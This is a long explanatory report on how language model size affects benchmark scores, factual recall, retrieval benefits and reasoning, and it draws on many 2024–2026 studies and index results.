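| Google | MedGemma 4B (4 billion, dense) | MedGemma 27B (27 billion, dense) | 6.6 |

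The larger model led by 7.2 points on average, or 4.9 points without Meta's pair. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, so their gap reflects nine months of progress in training as well as a 50-fold difference in total parameters. Alibaba's pair understates the advantage of size, because the 35B model has a third as many active parameters as the 9B and ran with thinking off while the 9B wrote thinking tokens. With thinking off for both, the 35B model leads by 4.3 points, which would bring the overall average to 7.7.

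Six pairs is a small sample. In the original comparison, which included closed models in two of the pairs, the lead just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance after Nananukul and Kejriwal corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.068).

The larger models' lead varied greatly with the type of question. In the open version, it works out to 7.7 points on the US exam, 8.3 on the Indian exams and 11.5 on MedBullets, but only 1.2 on PubMedQA, where two of the six larger models scored below their smaller counterparts. This is probably because PubMedQA provides the text needed to answer, while the exams test recall.

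Next, the researchers removed the answer options from the 2,576 questions outside PubMedQA. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the free-text answers, and an independent licensed veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. Across the original twelve models, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

Without answer options, the larger models led by 10.9 points. In the published scores for the same 2,576 questions with options, they led by 8.4 points, so removing the options added about 2.5. Comparing 10.9 with the 7.2-point lead would exaggerate the change, because the 7.2 includes PubMedQA, where size hardly mattered. For the closed models, compared in two pairs, the lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

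Guessing explains much of this. A model that knows a share k of the answers and picks one of four options at random on the rest scores 0.25 + 0.75k, which is the earlier chance correction in reverse. The gap between two models' scores is therefore three quarters of the gap in what they know. For the 13.4-point lead without options, the formula predicts a lead of 10.1 points with them, the same as the measured figure. For the open version, it predicts 8.2 points, and the measured lead is 8.4.

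Guessing explains only part of the overall drop, though, as it would lift the twelve models' average from 50.9% to 63%, not 82.3%. Models can also rule out implausible options or recognise an answer they could not have produced unaided. And some questions make little sense without their options, such as an Indian exam question that calls for "the true statement" about a tooth.

Whether the gap widens without answer options depends on the measure. With options, the smaller models in the original comparison averaged about 77% and the larger ones 87%, so the larger models made 44% fewer mistakes. Without options, the averages were about 44% and 58%, and the larger models made 24% fewer mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the gap widens in percentage points but not in odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), because scores with options are close to the maximum.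 For someone asking a model open questions, the number of mistakes is probably what matters, and the larger models make about 13 fewer per hundred questions without options, compared with 10 fewer with them.

Larger models might also lead because they remember more of these public questions. To check, the researchers showed each model only the four options and had it reconstruct the question. The larger open models succeeded more often, by 5.1 points. But in all six original pairs, the larger model was less likely than usual to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly. Familiarity with the test therefore probably explains little of the lead.

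### Index scores across developers

Artificial Analysis groups the nine tests in its main index into four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general ability. Tests in which the model works as an agent, such as by running commands, editing code or operating business software, make up 60% of the index. The longest of these uses tasks from simulated business projects lasting several weeks, with up to 500 steps per task. Factual questions make up 15%, research-level physics problems 10%, very hard exam questions 10% and questions about long PDF documents 5%.

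The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), as of November 2026. Each of the 12 models has a different developer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
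| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

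The largest model scores highest by a wide margin, and no model below 500 billion total parameters scores above 20. In the middle of the table, size predicts scores poorly. Mistral Large 4 scores below five models with half to three quarters of its parameters, and Qwen3.8 27B outscores models up to 18 times its size.

A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For these 12 models, the score has a rank correlation of 0.68 with total parameters and 0.47 with active parameters. In contrast, active parameters fitted better in the agent results for Qwen3.5, but 12 models are too few to settle which parameter count matters more.

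The gap between small and large models also depends on how hard the tests are. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) pointed out in August that Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. In November it scored 20, 12 points behind GLM-5.3, which also has 753 billion parameters. The drop from 52 to 20 was mainly because the November index uses much harder tests. GLM had also improved since August, so harder tests may account for only part of the wider gap.

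The older index also showed a narrow gap within the Qwen3.5 series. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) gives a score of 45 to that model in February, and Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives a score of 42 to Qwen3.5 27B in April.

### Why a single series isolates size better

When two models come from different developers, their size is only one of many differences. They usually also differ in training text, length of training, release date, tuning and thinking setting. In the comparison of small models by Lushtaku and colleagues, five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had these win rates on AlpacaEval:

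| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.44 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.09 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 0.09 |

SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.28, higher than two models about three times its size. The two Olmo models have the same size and developer, so something else must explain the gap between them, most obviously that one of them thinks before it answers. But within a series, the larger model did clearly better. EuroLLM's win rate rose from 0.01 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 9 billion.

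Differences between developers can hide the effect of size, as they do here, or inflate it. A developer that can afford to train a model with trillions of parameters can probably also afford better data and more tuning, and in a comparison across developers those advantages look like effects of size. Differences in release date can also distort the comparison. On the US medical licensing questions, Llama 2 70B scored 62.5% in 2023, while Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% in 2026.

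Comparing models within a series doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of size either. The Qwen3.5 series mixes dense and mixture-of-experts models, and models with the same generation number can differ in more than size. On a separate Artificial Analysis scale, Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters scores 318 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with 180 billion scores 320, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 341. Raising the thinking setting of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from high to maximum changes its score by five points, more than the gap between those two Qwen models.

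### Two studies that disagree about size

Two studies from 2026 compared many open models on specialised work and reached nearly opposite conclusions about size.

*HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) has 28 tasks in which a model must write or check material for particle physics software, such as the settings for a simulated collision. A program scores every answer from 0 to 1. Among the 34 deployments whose size is public, which range from 0.27 billion to 675 billion parameters, the rank correlation between total parameters and mean score was 0.74.

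Models of equal size still scored very differently. Qwen3 14B scored 0.815, while Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.336. Each model had one attempt per task, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since the mean score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed between 0.770 and 0.796 in five repeat runs.

The output format mattered even more than size. Singh and Vempati posed five of the requests in two ways. In one, the model wrote commands in the software's own language. In the other, it filled in named fields, which an ordinary program turned into commands. The 25 deployments below 50 billion parameters passed 2% of the tasks when writing commands and 65% when filling in fields. The other 17, which were larger or of undisclosed size, went from 22% to 92%. The scorer was stricter about stray formatting in commands, which inflates these gains somewhat,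 but the smaller models filling in fields still did far better than the others writing commands.

Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, ran 20 open models on a desktop workstation. The eight tasks included finding 40 planted breaches of a journal's author guidelines, correcting references and suggesting points for peer review. The rank correlations between size and score lay between −0.19 and +0.13, so scores did not consistently rise or fall with size. The largest model (81 gigabytes) found 36 of the 40 breaches, and a 17-gigabyte model found 33. The next three models above 60 gigabytes found 30, 27 and 16.

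Several features of the editorial study make a size effect hard to see. Its models span a 25-fold range of sizes, against a 2,500-fold range in the physics study, and the smallest was tested only on checking figures. Ozaki also measured size in gigabytes on disk, which depends on quantization as well as on the number of parameters. Qwen3.6 35B therefore appears at 23, 38 and 71 gigabytes, with the same number of parameters each time. Each model's score is its best across the prompts and settings that Ozaki tried, which favours models that had more tries.

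With only 17 models on most tasks, the measured rank correlation could be close to zero even if the true one were nearly 0.5. Ozaki therefore reports no detectable advantage of size, but does not claim that none exists.

The study includes one clean comparison of size, between GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B. The 20B model found 19 of the 40 breaches and the 120B model found 16, a difference small enough to be chance. On the medical questions, the 120B model was ahead by 6.1 points. A modest and inconsistent lead is not surprising, because the 120B model has nearly six times the total parameters of the 20B model but only 1.4 times the active ones.

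Failures unrelated to ability added noise to the results on the guideline task. In 12 of 62 runs the model found no breaches at all. In three of those it used its whole output allowance on thinking tokens, in two it ran out of time, and in five its output was unusable. The task also gave larger models little opportunity to do better. A 220-line program without a language model found 31 of the 40 breaches, and by Ozaki's count only four of the remaining nine required a judgement about meaning.

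## Factual recall and parameter count

Factual recall is the ability most closely tied to a model's size. A model can work out that 48 + 76 is 124 without having seen that sum before, but it can't work out the year a particular museum opened. Unless the prompt contains the year or the model can look it up, the year has to be stored in the parameters, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information.

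### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. A fact with two possible answers takes one bit, and a birthplace that could be any of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They trained language models from scratch on biographies that stated these facts in varied wording, then calculated the fewest bits each model must have stored from how accurately it reproduced the facts. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and designs when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

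Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters on random strings of bits instead of facts. A random string has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. They increased the amount of data until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

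The two estimates differ partly because Morris and colleagues count every memorised bit, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can reproduce after reading them in many wordings. Estimates also depend on the model and training setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the Morris procedure with its own small models and random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

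These estimates give a rough upper bound for a model with 27 billion parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts the information content of one invented biography at 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Bits in a 27B model | Equivalent biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, model full | 3.6 | 97 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | 54 billion | 1.1 billion |
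| Each fact met 100 times | 1 | 27 billion | 570 million |
| Met 1,000 times, then quantized to 4 bits | 0.7 | 19 billion | 400 million |
| Met 100 times, with seven tokens of junk per useful token | 0.05 | 1.4 billion | 28 million |

All five rows are extrapolated from experiments on smaller models, and a real model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and following instructions. Even allowing for this, the second row's estimate looks high. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, about a quarter of the capacity in that row. Yet models of this size fail to recall many facts in Wikipedia.

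The last row suggests why. Most facts appear only a few times in web text, surrounded by text that teaches nothing useful. In the experiment, that mixture cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a marker before the useful text, much as a site's name might precede each of its pages, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Data preparation can therefore matter as much as a large difference in model size.

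Quantization to 8 bits did not reduce capacity in these tests, but quantization to 4 bits reduced it by about two-thirds. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantization method, so other methods may lose less. They also tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less than the dense models. Experts that are not used for a given token still store facts.

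### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

Capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but accuracy does not, because most facts are rare. The frequency of names in large bodies of text roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the item ranked tenth appears about a tenth as often as the top one and the item ranked millionth about a millionth as often. Suppose that facts follow the same law, that a model stores the facts it met most often, and that users ask about each fact as often as the web mentions it. Then:

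share of questions answered ≈ log K / log M

Here K is the number of facts the model has stored and M is the number of facts that exist. If M is 10 billion, a model that stores 10 million facts can answer about 70% of the questions, one that stores 100 million can answer 80%, and one that stores a billion can answer 90%. Each tenfold increase in stored facts adds ten points, so going from 70% to 80% takes 90 million more facts, and going from 80% to 90% takes 900 million more.

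*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size across the BLOOM models. It also cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, built a test of 1,400 short factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 generated most of the easy questions. Li took the hard ones mainly from Wikidata and records of computer science researchers, because a model can't generate questions about facts it can't recall. Typical hard questions cover when an obscure institution was founded, or a little-known researcher's field and publications.

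Six reference models determined the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that none of them could answer. Li then tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line for each tier:

| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
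|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Size makes the most difference in the middle tiers, because nearly every model can answer the easiest questions and almost none can answer the hardest. Averaged over all seven tiers, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. At that rate, a model with 397 billion parameters should answer about 19 more questions per hundred than one with 27 billion. Size alone explains 91% of the variation in overall scores (R² = 0.91).

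The way Li selected the questions favours this result to some extent. Li sorted them into tiers by which models, ordered mostly by size, could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a larger reference model got wrong after a smaller one got them right. SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, provides better evidence. Size also explained 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores across ten open models with published results, although ten models is a small sample.

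#### Scatter around the line

The line predicts an individual model's score only loosely. Estimating a model's size from its score gives a 90% prediction interval from about a third of the estimate to just over three times it. This is equivalent to about 8 points either way, whereas doubling a model's size adds only about 5. A model may therefore easily score higher than one twice its size from a different developer.

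Some models fall much further from the line. Nemotron-70B scored like a model with about 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion. Li suspects that Scout declines to answer many questions. The test counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a cautious model can appear to have less factual knowledge than it does. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tier 5, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet.

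Li compared 30 models with thinking on and off and found that thinking added only 2.3 points on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The benefit was largest on moderately obscure facts and vanished in tier 7. Thinking can help a model recall only the facts it has stored.

#### Total parameters and release dates

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. These figures overstate the difference in predictive accuracy. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) examined the paper's first version and pointed out that most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that automatically lowers the R² for active parameters. They found that the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of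 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters.

Total parameters still predict factual recall better than active parameters do, and the storage experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li support this. In the agent tests of the Qwen3.5 models, however, active parameters fit the results better. A mixture-of-experts model may therefore recall as many facts as a dense model several times its active size but be worse at carrying out tasks.

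Newer models do not score noticeably higher on factual recall than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If ability per parameter doubled every few months, as is often claimed, scores would rise by 1.3 points a month. The data are consistent with a slow improvement, since the upper end of the 95% interval is about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from an 80% larger model. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the first version's data with controls for developer and model family and without the open reference models, and the trend stayed close to zero each time.

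#### One author, and a first version with errors

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, had serious faults. Li, the sole author, wrote in reply to Sturb and LawrenceC that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. That version subtracted points for wrong answers. The paper said that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong.

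Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, a closed model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. R² for the open models fell from 0.92 to about 0.8. Li's revised version, the source of the figures above, drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions. Its size estimates for closed models are still very rough, but the link between size and recall in open models remained after the reviewers' corrections.

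#### What makes a fact rare

The revised paper also shows that some facts about famous subjects are hard for models to recall. For the most prominent entities in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Many texts name a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. Founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest. Founding years of towns were much harder, probably because a town's founding date tends to appear in one section of one article. To judge whether a small model will know a fact, it helps to consider how often people write that fact down.

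### Knowing more and guessing less

A model that lacks a fact can say so or make something up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test for Artificial Analysis that measures both knowledge and guessing. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or declined. The test reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, along with two other measures:

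index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A score of −42 means that for every hundred questions, the model gave 42 more wrong answers than right ones. Three invented models show how different habits can lead to similar scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
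|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, always guesses | 35 | 65 | 0 | −30 | 100% |
| Knows less, often declines | 10 | 40 | 50 | −30 | 44% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The third model would have ranked fourth among the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three real models scored above zero. The index alone is therefore a poor measure of knowledge.

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size among open models, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the very large Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate open models. Yet Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than larger Kimi K2 models on the AA-Omniscience index because it guessed less and had a hallucination rate of 51%. How often a model guesses probably depends more on its tuning than on its size.

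In April 2026, the 27B model in the Qwen3.5 series scored −42 on the index and the 397B model scored −30, according to Artificial Analysis. The larger model has nearly 15 times the total parameters but fewer active ones, so the result fits the idea that factual knowledge depends on total parameters. The gap is unlikely to be luck, because scores hardly varied when Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. But the index does not show whether the larger model knew more or refused more often, since a 12-point rise could come from six wrong answers in every hundred becoming right or from twelve becoming refusals.

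Models with similar general skill can differ in factual knowledge. The 27B model and GPT-5 at its medium thinking setting both scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' main index at the time, but on AA-Omniscience the 27B model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Artificial Analysis concluded that models this small could not close the gap by thinking for longer.

The top scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and the April figures are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of those it failed to get right. LFM3-1.7B, one of the smallest models on the list, has a hallucination rate of 8%, among the lowest, presumably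 because it declines to answer most questions it doesn't know the answer to.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the passages found to the prompt. The facts are then stored on disk, which is far cheaper than storing them in a model's parameters.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well retrieval can substitute for model size and training. They trained six models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and built document collections of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. For each question, a search system added the five best-matching passages to the prompt. The nine tests covered science, common sense and general knowledge.

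Retrieving from a document collection with one token per model parameter (3 billion tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model) typically gave 91% of the largest gain from retrieval. Expanding the collection up to 20-fold added little.

Whether small or large models gained more from retrieval depended on the measure. On seven of the nine tests, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most for small models that had seen little training text. But on all six multiple-choice tests where Singh and colleagues could fit accuracy, larger and better-trained models gained more correct answers. For example, if a passage raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of a wrong option from 0.03 to 0.05, the right option becomes twice as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. Larger models were better at using a passage to distinguish between the options.

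The results were worst on the two tests closest to pure recall, SimpleQA and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). The share of exactly right answers barely changed on either, whatever the size of the model or the collection. This does not show that retrieval fails for factual questions in general, because the collections held a random sample of web text, which may often have lacked the answer, and no model had more than 3 billion parameters. Search quality also mattered, since queries written to resemble the answer found better passages on the knowledge-heavy tests.

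When Singh and colleagues retrieved documents from a model's own training data, the gain was 72–92% as large as with new documents. This fits the storage experiments, in which a fact had to appear hundreds of times in training for a model to store it efficiently. A model retains little of a page it was trained on only once, so it still helps to put that page in the prompt, where all of it is available.

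Retrieval requires extra storage and computation. The largest collection needed up to 80 gigabytes for its text and about 4 for its index, and the five passages added about 4,000 tokens to the model's input for each question. The search system also used an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any of the models it retrieved passages for.

#### When retrieval closes the gap

A small model can do nearly as well as a large one when the prompt contains the right passage and the question is about its content. The clearest evidence is the medical comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal, in which larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones on PubMedQA, where the prompt contains the research abstract.

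Retrieving the right passage can itself require knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model whose training data did not include the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Specialist abbreviations and old product names cause the same problem, and larger models are more likely to recognise them.

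Retrieval is also a weaker substitute for size when questions are hard because they require reasoning. Retrieval raised even the probability of the correct answer more for larger models on only two of the nine tests, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA. StrategyQA questions take several unstated steps, and Singh and colleagues also class CommonsenseQA as a reasoning test.

The source can also be wrong. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against other websites, founding years agreed about 95% of the time but company headquarters only 25%, often because the Wikidata entry was out of date. A small model with little stored knowledge is less likely to detect such an error.

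A model that chooses when to search has to recognise when it doesn't know the answer, because it won't search if it confidently invents one. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with search tools. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. The open model GPT-OSS 120B was about as accurate but guessed far more often. For a system built around search, the hallucination rate is probably a better basis for choosing a model than the parameter count.

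## Reasoning with more parameters or more thinking tokens

A model can work out an answer internally, so that the first token it writes is already the answer, or it can write intermediate steps and build on them. The number of layers limits internal reasoning, and the number of useful steps written limits reasoning in text. In tests so far, extra parameters help much more with internal reasoning. Thinking tokens let a small model do a good deal of what would otherwise take a larger one.

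### Why layers limit a single pass

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, sends each token through a stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Wider layers let a model do more work in parallel, but it needs more layers to do more work in sequence.

Some problems can be solved in fewer sequential steps than they seem to need. Adding 48 + 76 + 19 + 35 from left to right takes three additions, each of which depends on the one before. A model could instead add the first pair and the second pair in the same layer, then combine the two subtotals. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that, under idealised assumptions, such shortcuts let a wide enough transformer with L layers do between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 reasoning steps in one pass. That is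 three or four steps for three layers, and at least 511 for ten.

Writing tokens removes the limit that a fixed number of layers puts on sequential computation. Each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a hundred tokens give a hundred passes in a row. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, cites a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any logic circuit of size T if it writes T steps. A model can write more tokens for a harder problem without adding layers.

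He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested both limits on a task that offers no shortcut. An object with 60 possible orientations goes through a list of rotations, and the model has to name its final orientation. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. The researchers trained small transformers to answer in one pass and measured how many rotations each could follow:

| Layers | Rotations followed in one pass |
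|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the length of the rotation lists that models could handle. Models trained to write down the orientation after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is about chance. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations also stayed at chance. Extra tokens help on this task only when each one records a step that the next one uses.

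He and colleagues also prove that no transformer can do better than chance in one pass on tasks like this once the list is long enough. The proof does not give that length for any particular released model. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, makes the same point about a related bound, which takes effect only at prompt lengths far beyond anything a computer could hold. The theory explains why written steps help, but measuring how much they help requires tests.

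### What extra parameters add in a single pass

Kurtulush tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model series from 2024, on the same maths problems with and without written steps. Without steps, the models could write at most 32 tokens (64 on MATH), which left room only for an answer.

| Test and condition | 7B (28 layers) | 32B (64 layers) | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer only | 23.1% | 39.9% | 16.8 points |
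| GSM8K, steps written | 91.1% | 93.8% | 2.7 points |
| MATH, answer only | 16.8% | 31.9% | 15.1 points |
| MATH, steps written | 84.3% | 87.3% | 3.0 points |

The 32B model clearly outperforms the 7B model only when neither can write out its steps, partly because scores with written steps are already close to the maximum. Even so, the 7B model with written steps beat the 32B model without them by 51 points on GSM8K.

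Without written steps, the 32B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as problems needed more steps. It solved 54% of the problems that needed up to three steps, 18% of those that needed four to six, and 7% of those that needed more, though there were only 14 of these. With written steps, it solved between 91% and 98% in every group.

Memorization accounts for some of the larger model's lead. Its lead in answer-only accuracy shrank from 16.8 points on GSM8K to 11.2 points (30.4% versus 19.2%) on a version with new names and numbers. The number of layers doesn't fully explain the lead either. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, four more than the smaller Qwen model, but solved only 13.8% of the original problems without written steps.

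He et al. removed the thinking from four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models still solved between 13% and 33%, with the largest model doing best. Removing the thinking lowered accuracy by a similar amount at every size, 52 to 60 percentage points, so the share of problems that depended on thinking did not shrink in larger models.

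#### Layers that go unused

Having enough layers does not guarantee that a model can use them. He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none scored above 3% without thinking, even with only four rotations. A two-layer transformer trained on the task had followed eight rotations. The Qwen3 models had the harder task of looking up each rotation in a long prompt, but they also had many more layers.

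In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu found the same gap in models trained from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. A typical test gave three people's birth years, added that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asked when Bob was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and the best 8-billion-parameter models reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

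As a remedy, Allen-Zhu proposes putting reasoning examples into the training text early, but also expects that larger models could learn the skill. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that the ability to reach an answer before writing it out grows with model size but is weaker on harder problems.

Developers can also add sequential computation without adding parameters by using a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers more than once. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model built this way by a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, and Thinking Machines released another looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. Looping raises the limit on sequential computation in one pass, but by the argument of He and colleagues, any fixed number of loops is still too few for a long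 enough problem.

### The smallest model that can reason over a set of facts

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how many parameters a model needs to reason in a single pass. They define implicit reasoning as drawing a new conclusion from learned facts without writing any steps. For example, a model that has learned that A is B's father and B is C's father should be able to tell that A is C's grandfather.

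They generated artificial networks of up to 10,000 entities, in which rules of two to four links determined some of the facts. They replaced every name with a random number so that models could not take hints from the words, then trained models of 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on these facts alone. They tested each model on 1,000 facts that it had not seen but could deduce, each with ten answer options.

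Larger models did better up to a point. Beyond it, long training produced a U-shaped curve: the loss on unseen facts rose again with size, even though the loss on the training facts kept falling. The larger models were memorising instead of learning the rules. When the researchers stopped training each model at its best point, the larger ones could match the best smaller one. The "optimal size" is therefore the smallest size that reaches the best performance, and larger models need not reason worse.

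The optimal size depended on how complicated the network was. Wang and colleagues measure this with what they call graph search entropy:

H = N × (log λ + Hʳ)

N is the number of entities. Log λ measures how uncertain the next entity is on a random walk through the network, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. Hʳ measures how uncertain the type of the next link is. Across the artificial networks, the optimal size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of this entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The straight-line fit explained 85% of the variation. If a network grew by 1,000 entities with 10 bits each, the optimal size would rise by about 1.2 million parameters.

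The figure measures the uncertainty of a walk among stored facts, so it is not directly comparable to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, which is the information in the facts. Their number is 250 times larger, but this does not show that reasoning over a fact takes 250 times as many parameters as storing it.

The study makes a good case that, for a closed set of facts, the size a model needs depends on how the facts connect. In one test outside its own data, on FB15K-237, a real network of 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts, the predicted optimal size was close to the measured one.

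The study does not show that any released model is too large to reason well. In most of the artificial experiments, a model trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, so it saw every fact about a hundred times. Such repetition encourages memorising, and ordinary web text contains far less of it. The results were also noisier when the researchers wrote the facts as sentences, and they say that the findings do not transfer directly to training on large bodies of text. Layers and width varied together across the model sizes, so the study cannot separate their effects.

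### How extra tokens stand in for parameters

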